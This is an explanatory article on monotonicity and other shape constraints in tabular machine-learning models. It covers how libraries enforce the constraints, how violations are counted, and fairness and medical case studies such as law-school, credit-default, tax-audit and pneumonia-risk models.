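# Monotonicity and other shape constraints as safeguards in learned models: why they are imposed, how often unconstrained models break them, and what they cost

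## What shape constraints are, how they are enforced and how violations are counted

A shape constraint limits how a learned model's output can change when one of its inputs changes. The most common kind, monotonicity, requires that raising one input, with all others held fixed, never moves the output in the forbidden direction. For example, a lender may want a credit score that never drops because an applicant's income went up, and a hospital may want a risk estimate that never drops because a tumour is larger. Developers mostly impose these constraints on models that score people or risks from tables of data, with one row per case and one column per input (or feature).

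Without a constraint, a model can break even obvious rules. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained a two-layer neural network on 19,064 records to predict whether a person would pass the bar exam from two inputs: undergraduate grade average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. At an LSAT score of 15, the network rated a person with a GPA of 2.7 more likely to pass than a person with a GPA of 3.5. Despite their number, the records were sparse in places, and Wang and Gupta suspect that the network overfitted there, fitting chance patterns in a few records.

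The usual checks can easily miss monotonicity violations. Developers often judge a scoring model by its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case (here, someone who passed) above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But AUC averages over pairs of real people, and few of those pairs differ only in GPA. SHAP, a popular method for explaining trained models, splits one person's prediction into contributions from each input, but it doesn't constrain what the model predicts for anyone else.

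### What monotonicity requires

Write f(x, z) for the model's output, where z is the constrained feature and x stands for all the other inputs. The model is monotonically increasing in z if

f(x, z + d) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every d > 0.

For a smooth function, the condition means that the slope in z is never negative. Because the inequality is ≥ rather than >, flat stretches are allowed, and a model that ignores z altogether satisfies the condition. Reversing the inequality gives a decreasing constraint.

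The same x stands on both sides of the inequality, which is the formal version of "all else equal". scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, a chapter in the user guide of a widely used Python library, gives the example of a higher credit score that should raise the chance of getting a loan, and explains that the constraint only orders applicants who differ in credit score alone. Someone with a better credit score but larger debts may still be given a lower chance of a loan. The words "for every" matter just as much, because they extend the constraint to combinations of inputs that no training record contains.

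Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, call this all-else-equal version weak monotonicity, which is what most of the literature means by "monotonicity". Their strong monotonicity drops the all-else-equal condition, so an applicant whose income is at least as high as another's must get at least as good a decision, whatever else differs. Taken literally, this requires applicants with equal incomes to get the same decision, so the model can use only income.

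Group monotonicity extends either version to a set of constrained features. In the weak group version, the output must not fall when these features rise together and the remaining inputs, the free features, stay fixed. A model that is weakly monotone in each constrained feature meets this condition, because raising the features one at a time never lowers the output.

Sharma and Wehrheim also give an example with a table of five loan applicants, in which a longer employment contract never goes with a smaller loan. Their decision tree classifies all five correctly. But it returns a "high" loan for an applicant with an income of 30 (in thousands of dollars), no children and a contract of length 9, and a "medium" loan for the same applicant with a contract of length 10. None of the five rows combines an income of 30 or more with a contract shorter than 10, so testing the tree on the data could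 not have revealed the mistake. A pair like this, which differs only in constrained features and has its outputs in the wrong order, is called a violation, or counterexample.

Monotonicity fixes only the direction of a response. Other shape constraints govern how it bends:

- Under diminishing returns (concavity), each further step of the same size adds no more than the step before it: f(x, z + 2d) − f(x, z + d) ≤ f(x, z + d) − f(x, z). Together with monotonicity, this might describe the value of extra years of experience on a job application.
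- Convexity reverses that inequality, so each step adds at least as much as the last.
- A single-peaked response rises up to some point and falls afterwards, as crop yield does with rainfall.

Catching a breach of any of these takes three points along the feature, where monotonicity needs two.

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) traces shape constraints to the statistics of order restrictions, which had a book-length treatment by 1972. Monotone decision trees followed in 1992 and neural networks with non-negative weights in 1993. In 1997 researchers introduced a network design that can approximate any monotone function, as well as "monotonicity hints", which discourage violations during training but don't rule them out. For most of this time the constraints were meant to improve prediction, because knowing the direction of an effect makes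 an estimate from limited data less variable. Wang and Gupta later proposed using the same tools to make models respect social norms.

### How training enforces a constraint

Isotonic regression handles a single ordered input. Suppose a lender sorts past borrowers into three equally large bands, from fewest to most missed payments, and the default rates are 10, 20 and 15 percent. The drop from the second band to the third violates the rule that default rates must not fall as missed payments rise. The algorithm pools those two bands and replaces both rates with their mean, giving 10, 17.5 and 17.5 percent. This is the non-decreasing sequence closest to the observed rates in squared error.

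If the bands differ in size, the mean is weighted. If the third band held three times as many borrowers as the second, both would get 16.25. When a pooled block falls below its left-hand neighbor, the two are pooled as well. In bands of equal size, rates of 18, 20 and 10 first become 18, 15 and 15, and then 16 throughout. The fitted curve is flat wherever bands have been pooled.

A generalized additive model (GAM) computes its score as a sum of one curve per input, so each curve can be constrained separately. If the income curve never falls, raising income never lowers the score, whatever the values of the other inputs. When the curve consists of straight segments between fixed points, this constraint requires the height at each point to be at least the height at the point before. Diminishing returns also requires that no segment be steeper than the one before it. An optimizer then looks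 for the best heights that satisfy these inequalities. Wang and Gupta trained their monotone GAMs with TensorFlow Lattice, an open-source package built for such constraints. A plain GAM cannot represent interactions, such as an effect of income that depends on age.

Gradient-boosted trees have interactions and are harder to constrain. A tree sends each case through a series of threshold tests ("income under 30?") until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, which holds a number. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A sum of functions that never fall also never falls, so keeping each tree monotone is enough to make the whole model monotone.

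The training algorithm grows a tree by trying out candidate splits and keeping the one that most reduces the error. To enforce an increasing constraint, it must reject any split on the constrained feature that would put a higher value on the left, where the feature is low, than on the right, but this check alone does not guarantee that the whole tree is increasing. A comment in scikit-learn's test code, *test monotonic contraints*, sketches a tree with one feature whose first split gives 5 on the left and 10 on the right. Suppose both sides are split again, the left into 3 and 9 (with twice as many cases in the first leaf, so that the average is still 5) and the right into 8 and 12. Each split has its lower value on the left, but the leaves from left to right are 3, 9, 8 and 12, so the prediction falls from 9 to 8 when a case moves from the second leaf to the third.

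The remedy is to pass bounds down the tree. After a split on a constrained feature, the code in scikit-learn's *grower.py* takes the midpoint of the two new values, here 7.5, and makes it an upper bound for all later nodes on the left and a lower bound for all later nodes on the right. The second leaf can then hold at most 7.5, and the leaves become 3, 7.5, 8, 12. A split on an unconstrained feature adds no new bound but passes the existing ones to both branches, so the rule holds for every combination of the other inputs.

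The midpoint is safe but stricter than necessary. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, describe a case where the first split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. A second split, on an unconstrained feature, then divides the right side into an upper part with 0.5 and a lower part with 0.8. Some points at the lower left have a true value of 0.7, and giving them that value would not violate the constraint because their neighbors on the right have 0.8.

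LightGBM's midpoint rule nevertheless caps them at 0.45. A looser rule that uses the lowest value present on the right allows 0.5, and a slower one that tracks separate bounds for separate regions allows the full 0.7. LightGBM's documentation now lists similar "intermediate" and "advanced" methods. The default is still the basic method, which, according to the documentation, "over-constrains the predictions".

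A second source of waste is greedy tree building. The algorithm takes the split with the largest immediate gain, without accounting for how a constrained split near the root restricts every split below it. Auguste and colleagues therefore penalize constrained splits in the top levels of a tree. On the Adult data set (48,842 census records, used to predict who earns over $50,000 a year), their best combination reduced the loss of a constrained LightGBM model by up to 1 percent early in training and by around 0.1 percent later on. These gains are small and come from one data set, but they suggest that when a constrained model does worse than an unconstrained one, part of the gap can come from the enforcement algorithm rather than the constraint itself.

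According to XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, the constraint can eliminate every candidate split when the algorithm considers only a limited number of thresholds, which leaves the trees needlessly shallow. For trees whose leaves hold several outputs, XGBoost gives two out-of-order children a common value within the inherited bounds, which is again isotonic pooling. According to Koklev's *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), CatBoost grows symmetric trees and adjusts the leaf values in every boosting round to keep the whole model monotone.

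The guarantee also has gaps. LightGBM has an option to fit a small linear model inside each leaf, but it enforces constraints only when choosing the splits, not when fitting those linear models, so the guarantee does not hold when both options are used. Neither LightGBM nor scikit-learn can constrain a categorical feature, whose values have no order. In scikit-learn, the training algorithm sends missing values left or right at each split, whichever reduces the error more, and the constraint as defined does not cover how an applicant with no recorded income should compare with one who reported a low income.

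All of these are hard constraints, which make violations impossible by construction. A soft constraint only discourages them, by adding a penalty to the prediction error for each violation found in the training data. *DIM* (2025) uses a typical design for neural networks, which compares the change in the prediction with the change in a linear baseline. The penalty is zero if the prediction's change is at least as large as the baseline's, and otherwise grows with the shortfall.

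Penalties are easy to add to almost any model, which explains much of their appeal. But the optimizer can trade a violation for a gain in accuracy, and the penalty applies only at the points the training procedure checks. Tan objects that penalties reduce the number of violations without ruling any out, and that the remaining violations depend on the input and are hard to audit. Neural networks do not have to rely on penalties, since some architectures guarantee monotonicity.

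### How to count violations

If a model has no hard constraint, its violations have to be measured. The basic test raises one constrained feature of a case by some amount d, holds the other features fixed, and compares the model's outputs for the two versions. The violation rate is the share of tested pairs whose outputs are in the wrong order. Sharma and Wehrheim's random tests draw the first case in each pair at random, then draw a second with the same unconstrained features and equal or higher constrained ones. Other methods use a solver to search for violations directly.

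A violation rate means little without its step size, the distance between the two inputs being compared. In a made-up example from XGBoost's documentation, the response to the first input follows 5x + sin(10πx) for x between 0 and 1, which is a rising line with waves on it. A model that reproduced this curve exactly would slope downward over about 45 percent of the range, so with a tiny step about 45 percent of the tested pairs would be violations. With a step of 0.2, the length of exactly one wave, the same model's output would rise by 1 every time and the violation rate would be zero.

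Real predictions show a similar pattern. A survival curve gives the probability that a patient is still alive after each length of time, so it can only go down. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) checked predicted curves on 54 data sets and counted the patients whose curve rose between any two neighboring time points. Finer time grids led to more violations, partly because closer points have nearly equal true values, which a little noise can reverse, and partly because each curve has more places where it could rise. The violations were small, with a rise of about 0.01 in probability on average and never more than 0.02 for any model and grid, so reporting only their frequency would make these models look worse than they are.

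That count was of people with at least one violation, not of violating pairs, and the two can differ widely. If a test tries twenty steps per person and each person has exactly one violation, 5 percent of the pairs are violations but 100 percent of the people have one. *Talking Trees* (2025) also counts by case. Its index subtracts the number of cases with any violation from the number with none, then divides by the total. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 0.8 means that one case in ten has a violation. LightGBM with constraints scores exactly 1 because the constraints rule out violations.

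The violation rate also depends on where the test points lie. For the ten tree ensembles in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025), between 0.61 and 35.45 percent of 10,000 points drawn at random from the feature space gave non-monotonic results. Such points often describe people who are rare or do not exist. Suppose a model violates monotonicity at every point in a region that makes up 30 percent of the feature space but holds 2 percent of applicants, and nowhere else. Uniform sampling then gives a violation rate of 30 percent, while sampling from real applicants gives 2 percent. The 2 percent rate is closer to the harm done today, and the 30 percent rate is a better warning of what could happen if the applicants change. The two rates should often differ, because overfitting is worst where data are sparse.

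Holding all other features fixed is an assumption about how cases differ. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) tested the TBS, a scoring system for organ transplants that uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, under three assumptions about how a patient's other features change with the one being tested. Among patients aged 40 to 59, the violation rate was around 10 percent under one assumption and over 50 percent under the other two. Most of the violations in the two higher rates were not statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing, so the 50 percent figure calls for caution. Even so, a fivefold difference from one modeling choice is a good reason to check how studies generated their pairs before comparing their rates.

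### What a hard constraint guarantees

A hard constraint is a safeguard because it holds even on inputs nobody tested. Testing cannot guarantee this. If 10,000 random pairs show no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or 300 people for a lender with a million applicants. It could be higher still if the applicants do not resemble the test points. When bounds are passed down every tree, or an income curve can only rise, the guarantee follows from the model's structure and needs no sample. It also survives retraining on next year's data, whereas the old test results don't apply to the new model. Under Tan's strict standard, a model that breaks a constraint that is a norm is inadmissible however accurate it is, and satisfying the constraint on average over a validation set is not enough.

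The guarantee does not cover accuracy. In XGBoost's example the waves are real, but the constrained model flattens them and keeps only the trend. Wang and Gupta point out that a constraint can lower test accuracy when the training and test data share a bias, because the model may no longer reproduce it. The lower accuracy is then an intended result of the constraint.

A monotone response is a property of the model's function and does not establish a causal effect. Even if predicted default risk never rises with income, a pay raise might not make a given borrower safer. "All else equal" may not describe a change that anyone could make. If a model contains both income and the ratio of debt to income, raising income while holding the ratio fixed means raising debt too.

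The developer has to choose the direction of each constraint, and no algorithm can confirm that the choice is right. Koklev sets directions for credit models from economic reasoning, earlier literature and the training data alone, and leaves a feature unconstrained when the evidence is mixed. Koklev also checks how the data encode each feature. A developer who reasons that a better credit grade lowers risk will set the wrong sign if the data store the best grade as 1, and the libraries will enforce that sign as strictly as a correct one.

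## Law school, credit card and school funding models: constraints as rules of fair treatment

Developers usually choose the direction of a constraint based on a belief about the world. For example, larger debts make default more likely, so predicted risk should not fall as debts grow. Wang and Gupta offer a different reason for constraints, arguing that some inputs should never count against a person, even if the training data show the opposite pattern. On this view, the data don't have to confirm the constraint's direction, because the constraint expresses how a decision-maker ought to treat people.

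### Duties and statistical goals

The argument for models whose scores determine a benefit, such as a scholarship or a better credit rating, rests on two principles. "Do not penalize good attributes" means that a higher grade, more work experience or an earlier payment must not lower a person's score. "Favor the less fortunate" means that being poorer (or sicker, on a transplant waiting list) may raise a score but must not lower it, if there are no other relevant differences. Wang and Gupta find similar norms in many places. A parking fine should not fall as the car stays longer, a juvenile should not get a harsher penalty than an adult for the same crime, and an app that recommends babysitters' pay should not recommend less for more hours.

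Both principles translate into monotonicity constraints. Wang and Gupta call them deontological, meaning that an act is right if it follows the right rule. They class most research on fairness in machine learning as consequentialist, because it judges a model by its results for whole groups. Statistical parity, for example, requires a model to give different groups the same average score. That average depends on who applies, so a model that meets the goal on last year's applicants may miss it on this year's. A monotonicity constraint holds regardless of who applies. Narayan and Zhao (2020), in *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, point out that a developer can promise people before training begins that the model will never penalize a higher GPA.

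Wang and Gupta also use the term "prima facie duties", from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Such a duty always counts in favor of an act, but a stronger duty can outweigh it. An all-else-equal constraint works similarly. Poverty can never lower a school's score, but a richer school can still score higher because of its other inputs. So even a hard constraint fixes only the direction of an input's effect, and the data determine its size.

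The trained model may also give a school's poverty level no weight, and it would then satisfy "favor the less fortunate" without favoring poorer schools. Wang and Gupta mention a strict version of monotonicity that would rule this out, but in their experiments they only require that poorer schools not score lower.

### How violations get into a model

Wang and Gupta illustrate the problem with a hypothetical model that scores résumés by years of experience. The curve that best fits the training data dips in two places. At the low end, the model has overfitted a few noisy records. At the high end, the people who rated the training résumés had discriminated against older candidates, and the model learned to do the same. Collecting more ratings from the same people would smooth out the first dip but not the second.

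Sparse data can often cause violations of monotonicity. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, simulated an outcome that always rises with a count, such as the number of missed payments, but by smaller and smaller steps. They generated 10,000 noisy records, computed the average outcome for each count from 0 to 4, and checked whether the averages rose with the count. They repeated this 1,000 times.

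The order was wrong in 0.7 percent of the runs at the lowest noise level and in 24.9 percent at the highest. Making high counts rarer had a similar effect, raising the share from 3.4 to 29.8 percent. If the average count is 0.5, only about 16 of the 10,000 records have a count of 4. The true values for counts of 3 and 4 are also close together, so a little noise can reverse their order and make a seemingly large data set contradict a true rule.

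### Three experiments

Wang and Gupta trained GAMs with and without constraints on three public data sets. They used 70 percent of each for training, 10 percent for choosing the learning rate and 20 percent for testing. The table gives the test results.

| Data set and measure | Inputs | Constrained inputs | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar passage, accuracy | 2 | 2 | 94.89% | 94.97% |
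| Credit default, accuracy | 2 | 1 | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit default, accuracy | 24 | 6 | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| School funding, AUC | 2 | 2 | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| School funding, AUC | 28 | 2 | 0.746 | 0.746 |

**Bar passage.** The neural network trained on the 19,064 law school records gave lower scores for some higher grades. For a student with a GPA of 2.5, it also gave a higher score for an LSAT result of 10 than for 15. Gradient-boosted trees penalized some higher grades and test scores too. Even the unconstrained GAM violated monotonicity in GPA. The constrained GAM had no violations, and its test accuracy was slightly higher than that of all three unconstrained models.

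This accuracy comparison is weak evidence, though, because 94.86 percent of the students in the data passed the bar. A model that predicted "pass" for everyone would do about as well as any of the four. The test set had about 5,450 students, so the gap between the two GAMs is about four people. In a TensorFlow tutorial that repeats the experiment with a model that allows interactions, test accuracy was 94.80 percent without constraints and 94.87 percent with them, a difference of three students. The tutorial's boosted trees predicted that only 4 of 2,328 validation students would fail, but 125 did. If a model almost never predicts failure, a change in how it ranks people will hardly affect its accuracy.

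A committee awarding scholarships cares about the ranking, for which AUC is a better measure. Chen and Zhang report an AUC of 0.889 both with and without constraints on a version of the law school data with more inputs, including law school grades. This is better evidence that the constraints did little harm here. Their unconstrained model gave lower scores for better first-year grades, and Chen and Zhang object that this could discourage students from working hard in their first year.

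That example is less clear-cut because the model also had each student's cumulative law school GPA. Of two students with the same cumulative GPA, the one with the better first year did worse afterwards, and falling grades might be a real warning sign. A student who works harder in the first year would normally raise both numbers, so comparing students with the same cumulative GPA doesn't describe the choice that students face.

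**Credit default.** The second data set covers 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan in 2005. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes its repayment inputs as running from −1 (paid on time) to 9 (nine or more months late). Wang and Gupta wanted to ensure that paying sooner never counts against anyone.

Their smaller model used only marital status and April repayment status. Only 122 borrowers in the training data were three or more months late, and their default rates were erratic. The unconstrained GAM reproduced these rates, so it predicted a lower default risk for people 5 to 6 months overdue than for people 2 to 3 months overdue. A borrower could have improved their score by leaving a bill unpaid for another three months. The constraint removed this reversal without lowering test accuracy. Accuracy is somewhat more informative here than in the law school data because, by Koklev's count,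 22.1 percent of the borrowers defaulted.

TensorFlow's rerun of the two-input experiment had nearly the same result: accuracy was 81.68 percent without constraints and 81.72 percent with them. But its code constrains both inputs, including marital status, whose number codes have no meaningful order. The accompanying text only gives a reason for constraining repayment, so the constraint on marital status looks like a mistake. Accuracy barely changed even with that constraint, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that a constraint is harmless.

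With all 24 inputs and constraints on the six monthly repayment inputs, test accuracy fell by 1.16 percentage points. Wang and Gupta put this down to the randomness of the sample, because training accuracy had barely moved (from 82.44 to 82.35 percent). Their explanation can be checked roughly. The test set had about 6,000 people, so the standard error of a single accuracy figure is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 6,000) ≈ 0.005, or half a percentage point.

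If each model had been tested on its own sample of 6,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, and the observed drop would be 1.65 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten, so the explanation is plausible on this calculation.

But both models were tested on the same 6,000 people, so an unusually hard test set would have hurt both and can't explain why only one did worse. The comparison depends only on the people the models disagreed about, and the unconstrained model was correct on about 70 more of them than the constrained one. If the models are equally good and disagree on d people, this margin has a standard error of about √d. If they disagreed on 600 people, a tenth of the test set, the standard error would be about 24.5, and a margin of 70 would be almost three standard errors from zero.

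The margin would fall within the usual 95 percent range of chance variation only if the models disagreed on more than a fifth of the test set. That is hard to believe of two models that have the same design and training data and each classify about four in five people correctly. Wang and Gupta do not report the number of disagreements, so we can't be sure, but chance variation in the test sample probably doesn't explain the whole margin.

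An unlucky training run may still be the cause, and repeating the experiment on several random splits would test this. It is also plausible that the constraint itself lowered performance, since Koklev later found that constraints on the same data reduced AUC by 1.1 percent on average. Such a loss would not refute the argument for the constraint, which never assumed that fairness would leave performance unchanged. But a lender deciding whether to adopt the rule would want to consider the size of the loss along with its legal duties.

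**School funding.** Wang and Gupta used the third data set to test the rule "favor the less fortunate". On DonorsChoose.org, teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects. The data cover 619,327 projects, and the site labeled 5.91 percent of them "exciting", a category that depends partly on whether the project was fully funded. Predictions of this label could determine which projects potential donors see first. Wang and Gupta required that the model's score never fall as a school's poverty level rises or as a project reaches more students.

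The unconstrained two-input model broke both rules. It gave schools at poverty level 2 lower scores than schools at level 1, which are less poor, regardless of how many students the project reached. It also scored projects that reach 30 to 100 students above those that reach more than 100. Adding constraints fixed both problems without lowering test AUC.

This was an easy test, however, because the two constrained inputs carry almost no information about which projects the site will call exciting. A model using only those two had an AUC of 0.517, barely above chance, so constraining them could not worsen predictions much. In the larger model, nearly all the predictive power comes from the 26 unconstrained features.

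### Fair to each person, unequal on average

A model that never scores a poorer applicant below an otherwise identical richer one can still give poorer applicants lower scores on average. Suppose the constrained feature has two values, j for richer applicants and k for poorer ones, and the model has one other input, X, which is 1 if the applicant has passed an entrance exam and 0 otherwise.

| | Share with X = 0 | Share with X = 1 | Score if X = 0 | Score if X = 1 | Average score |
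|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group j (richer) | 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Group k (poorer) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 |

The richer group has a third of the poorer group's share at X = 0 and twice its share at X = 1. Group k gets the higher score at both values of X, so the model is monotone. Yet the averages are

- for j: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66
- for k: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48

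and the richer group comes out well ahead. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses in the total. Far more of the richer applicants have passed the exam, and the exam matters more to the score than poverty does.

Wang and Gupta prove that the reversal has a limit. Their Lemma 1 assumes that scores are never negative, that f(x, j) ≤ f(x, k) for every x, and that no value of X is more than C times as common in group j as in group k. Then the average score of group j is at most C times that of group k. Write p_j(x) and p_k(x) for the share of each group with X = x. The proof takes three steps:

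1. The average for j is Σ p_j(x) f(x, j). By monotonicity, replacing each f(x, j) with f(x, k) can only raise the sum, so the average is at most Σ p_j(x) f(x, k).
2. Since p_j(x) ≤ C p_k(x) and scores are not negative, this second sum is at most Σ C p_k(x) f(x, k).
3. Taking C outside the sum leaves C times the average for k.

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums and densities replace the shares. In the example, C is the larger of 0.2/0.6 and 0.8/0.4, which is 2. By the lemma, group j's average can be at most 2 × 0.48 = 0.96, and it is actually 0.66. The bound can't be tightened in general. If both groups scored 0 at X = 0 and 0.9 at X = 1, group j would average 0.72, exactly twice group k's 0.36.

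The strength of the lemma's guarantee depends on C. If the groups have identical distributions of X, C is 1 and the paradox can't occur. If some value of X occurs only in group j, no finite C exists and the lemma guarantees nothing. More inputs tend to raise C, which weakens the guarantee. For example, ten independent inputs, each with a largest ratio of 2, give a C of 1,024.

The school funding results fit this pattern. Wang and Gupta compared the shares of projects that the model selected at each poverty level. In the two-input model, adding the constraints cut the largest advantage of a less poor group over a poorer one from 0.70 to 0.02 percentage points. With 28 inputs, it fell only from 0.75 to 0.26 points. Among projects that really were exciting, the 28-input model's gap fell only from 0.40 to 0.33 points. All of these gaps were small even without the constraints.

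Wang and Gupta also prove, in Lemma 2, that replacing a trained model's scores with the closest monotone ones cannot increase the average violation of parity between neighboring groups. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the differences between neighbors cancel when added up, leaving only the difference between the first group and the last, so groups in the middle can end up further apart.

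For example, suppose the scores for poverty levels 0, 1 and 2 are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 at one value of X, and all 0.2 at another. If everyone at level 1 has the first value of X and everyone at level 2 has the second, level 1 scores 0.5 and the poorer level 2 scores 0.2. Isotonic pooling changes the first set of scores to 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. This raises level 1's score to 0.7 and leaves level 2's at 0.2, so the gap between them widens from 0.3 to 0.5.

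Equal averages across groups don't guarantee fair treatment of individuals. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team that accepts every man above a certain height and every woman below it. If men and women had the same distribution of heights and the cutoff were the median, both sexes would have the same acceptance rate, but at any given height the team would accept only one sex.

Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, found that a similar problem can arise when developers train a model to equalize groups. They arrived at monotonicity independently of Wang and Gupta, by considering the resentment people feel when someone with worse qualifications gets a better result. They trained a neural network on law school data to predict first-year grades, with a penalty for any difference between the average predictions for men and women. The women in the data tended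 to have higher college grades and lower LSAT scores. When the penalty was strong, the network learned to favor low LSAT scores among people with high grades, and many applicants could have improved their chances by reporting a lower score.

Cole and Williamson show in a simulated example that a model can reduce group disparity without penalizing people for being better qualified. Without any fairness measure, the majority group had 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance. A parity penalty cut this ratio to 1.13 but gave a wide range of better-qualified people lower chances than some less-qualified ones. Adding a monotonicity constraint fixed this problem, and the ratio was 1.11. At the same level of group disparity on three real data sets, their monotone networks were about as accurate as the other models or slightly less accurate.

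### Objections and later tests

One objection is that a constraint does not remove bias from the labels. Suppose biased raters give candidates with 20 years of experience an average of 8 points and equally many candidates with 30 years only 6, when both groups deserve 8. Isotonic pooling gives everyone 7, which raises the older candidates' score by a point but takes a deserved point from the younger ones. If the model also has each candidate's graduation year, the age discrimination can return through that input. Wang and Gupta accept much of this. They write that developers must identify and constrain all relevant features for the method to be completely effective, and that inputs that stand in for a sensitive one are also a problem for group measures.

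Missing inputs can also produce violations, even when the data are accurate. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a GPA of 2.7. If its students are strong, a GPA of 2.7 indicates a better chance of passing the bar than a somewhat higher GPA from elsewhere. A constraint protects students from elsewhere from an undeserved lower score, but it may undervalue the students from this university. Adding the university as an input would help both groups, since the model could then compare grades within each university. Wang and Gupta take the inputs as given and treat choosing good ones as a separate task.

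The hardest objection is that the two principles can require opposite effects from the same input. A university that awards scholarships might favor applicants with a high family income, because it predicts graduation, or those with a low one, because it is a misfortune that deserves support. Only a model that ignores income satisfies both rules. Wang and Gupta acknowledge that reasonable ethical stances can conflict and that some people object to using grades and test scores at all, and they don't claim to settle such disputes. They claim that laypeople can understand and discuss constraints much more easily than the weights of a neural network.

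Chen and Zhang extend the argument to comparisons between inputs. They want a recent missed payment to count at least as heavily as an old one, even if the data suggest the opposite, because people should have the chance to put past mistakes behind them. Many would agree, but if old missed payments do predict default better, someone has to bear the cost of ignoring that, perhaps other borrowers through higher interest rates, and calling the rule a duty doesn't settle who it should be.

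A later study of tax audits offers a test of "favor the less fortunate" when the model allocates a burden instead of a benefit. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used about 71,900 randomly selected audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), in which the share of people who understated their taxes rose with income. But a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained to predict who had understated their taxes directed almost all audits at people with lower-middle and middle incomes and none at the top fifth.

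Black and colleagues then required that the audit rate never fall from one tenth of the income distribution to the next higher one. This rule applies to group averages, so it does not guarantee that, of two taxpayers who differ only in income, the richer is at least as likely to be audited. It cost about $50 million of $3.05 billion in recovered taxes. Under the rule, every income group from the fourth tenth upward had the same audit rate, rather than one that rose with income.

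Changing what the model predicted worked much better. When Black and colleagues trained it to predict the amount of unpaid tax instead of the probability of an error, audit rates rose almost steadily with income without any constraint, and recovered taxes rose to $10.2 billion. However, 23.3 percent of these audits found no substantial error, up from 3.5 percent, and they cost the IRS about six times as much. Still, the original model broke the norm largely because it had the wrong target, and the constraint left that target in place. The researchers caution that they did not derive their rule from a full welfare analysis. Such an analysis would have to include what audits cost taxpayers and how they affect future cheating, and it might not favor audit rates that always rise with income.

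## A bladder cancer model that predicted lower risk for worse disease

Medical records can mislead a model even when they are accurate, because doctors act on what they see before the outcome occurs. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

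The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs. Another method produced readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent such patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

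The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from a neural network, but they decided against using a network on patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women, for example, had also received more aggressive care, the network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

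Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86 percent) died. (Some later accounts give the outcome as hospital readmission, which the paper covers in a separate case study.) They trained a GAM with ten pairwise interactions added. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and it again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or stronger treatment. A developer has to notice such a term before setting it to zero or redrawing it by hand.

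### How treatment makes severity look harmless

Clinical researchers call this the treatment paradox. Suppose a disease returns in 50 percent of severe cases and 30 percent of mild ones without strong treatment, and strong treatment cuts each risk by 60 percent. Doctors give the treatment to most severe patients and few mild ones.

| | Recurrence without strong treatment | Recurrence with it | Share who receive it | Recurrence in the records |
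|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 20% | 90% | 23% |
| Mild | 30% | 12% | 10% | 28.2% |

The last column is a weighted average. For severe patients it is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23, and for mild patients 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.2. Severe patients do worse at either level of treatment, yet the disease returns less often among them overall, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. With these risks, the order reverses when more than about 73 percent of severe patients receive the strong treatment.

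A model that has severity but not treatment as an input will learn the figures in the last column. Its predictions are correct as long as doctors keep treating patients the same way. But if a clinic skips the strong treatment because the model predicted a 23 percent risk, the patient's risk is 50 percent. As with the biased résumé ratings, collecting more of the same data would not help.

Adding treatment as an input would fix this example, but real treatment decisions often depend on information the model doesn't have. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model of cardiovascular disease built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. The model predicts a five-year risk of 11 percent for a woman who takes blood pressure medication and 8 percent for a woman who doesn't but whose other inputs are the same. The drug is unlikely to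 be the cause. Doctors probably prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, so treatment looks harmful because it is a sign of severity. This differs from the pneumonia data, where severity looked harmless because severe cases were treated.

### Testing the direction of each feature

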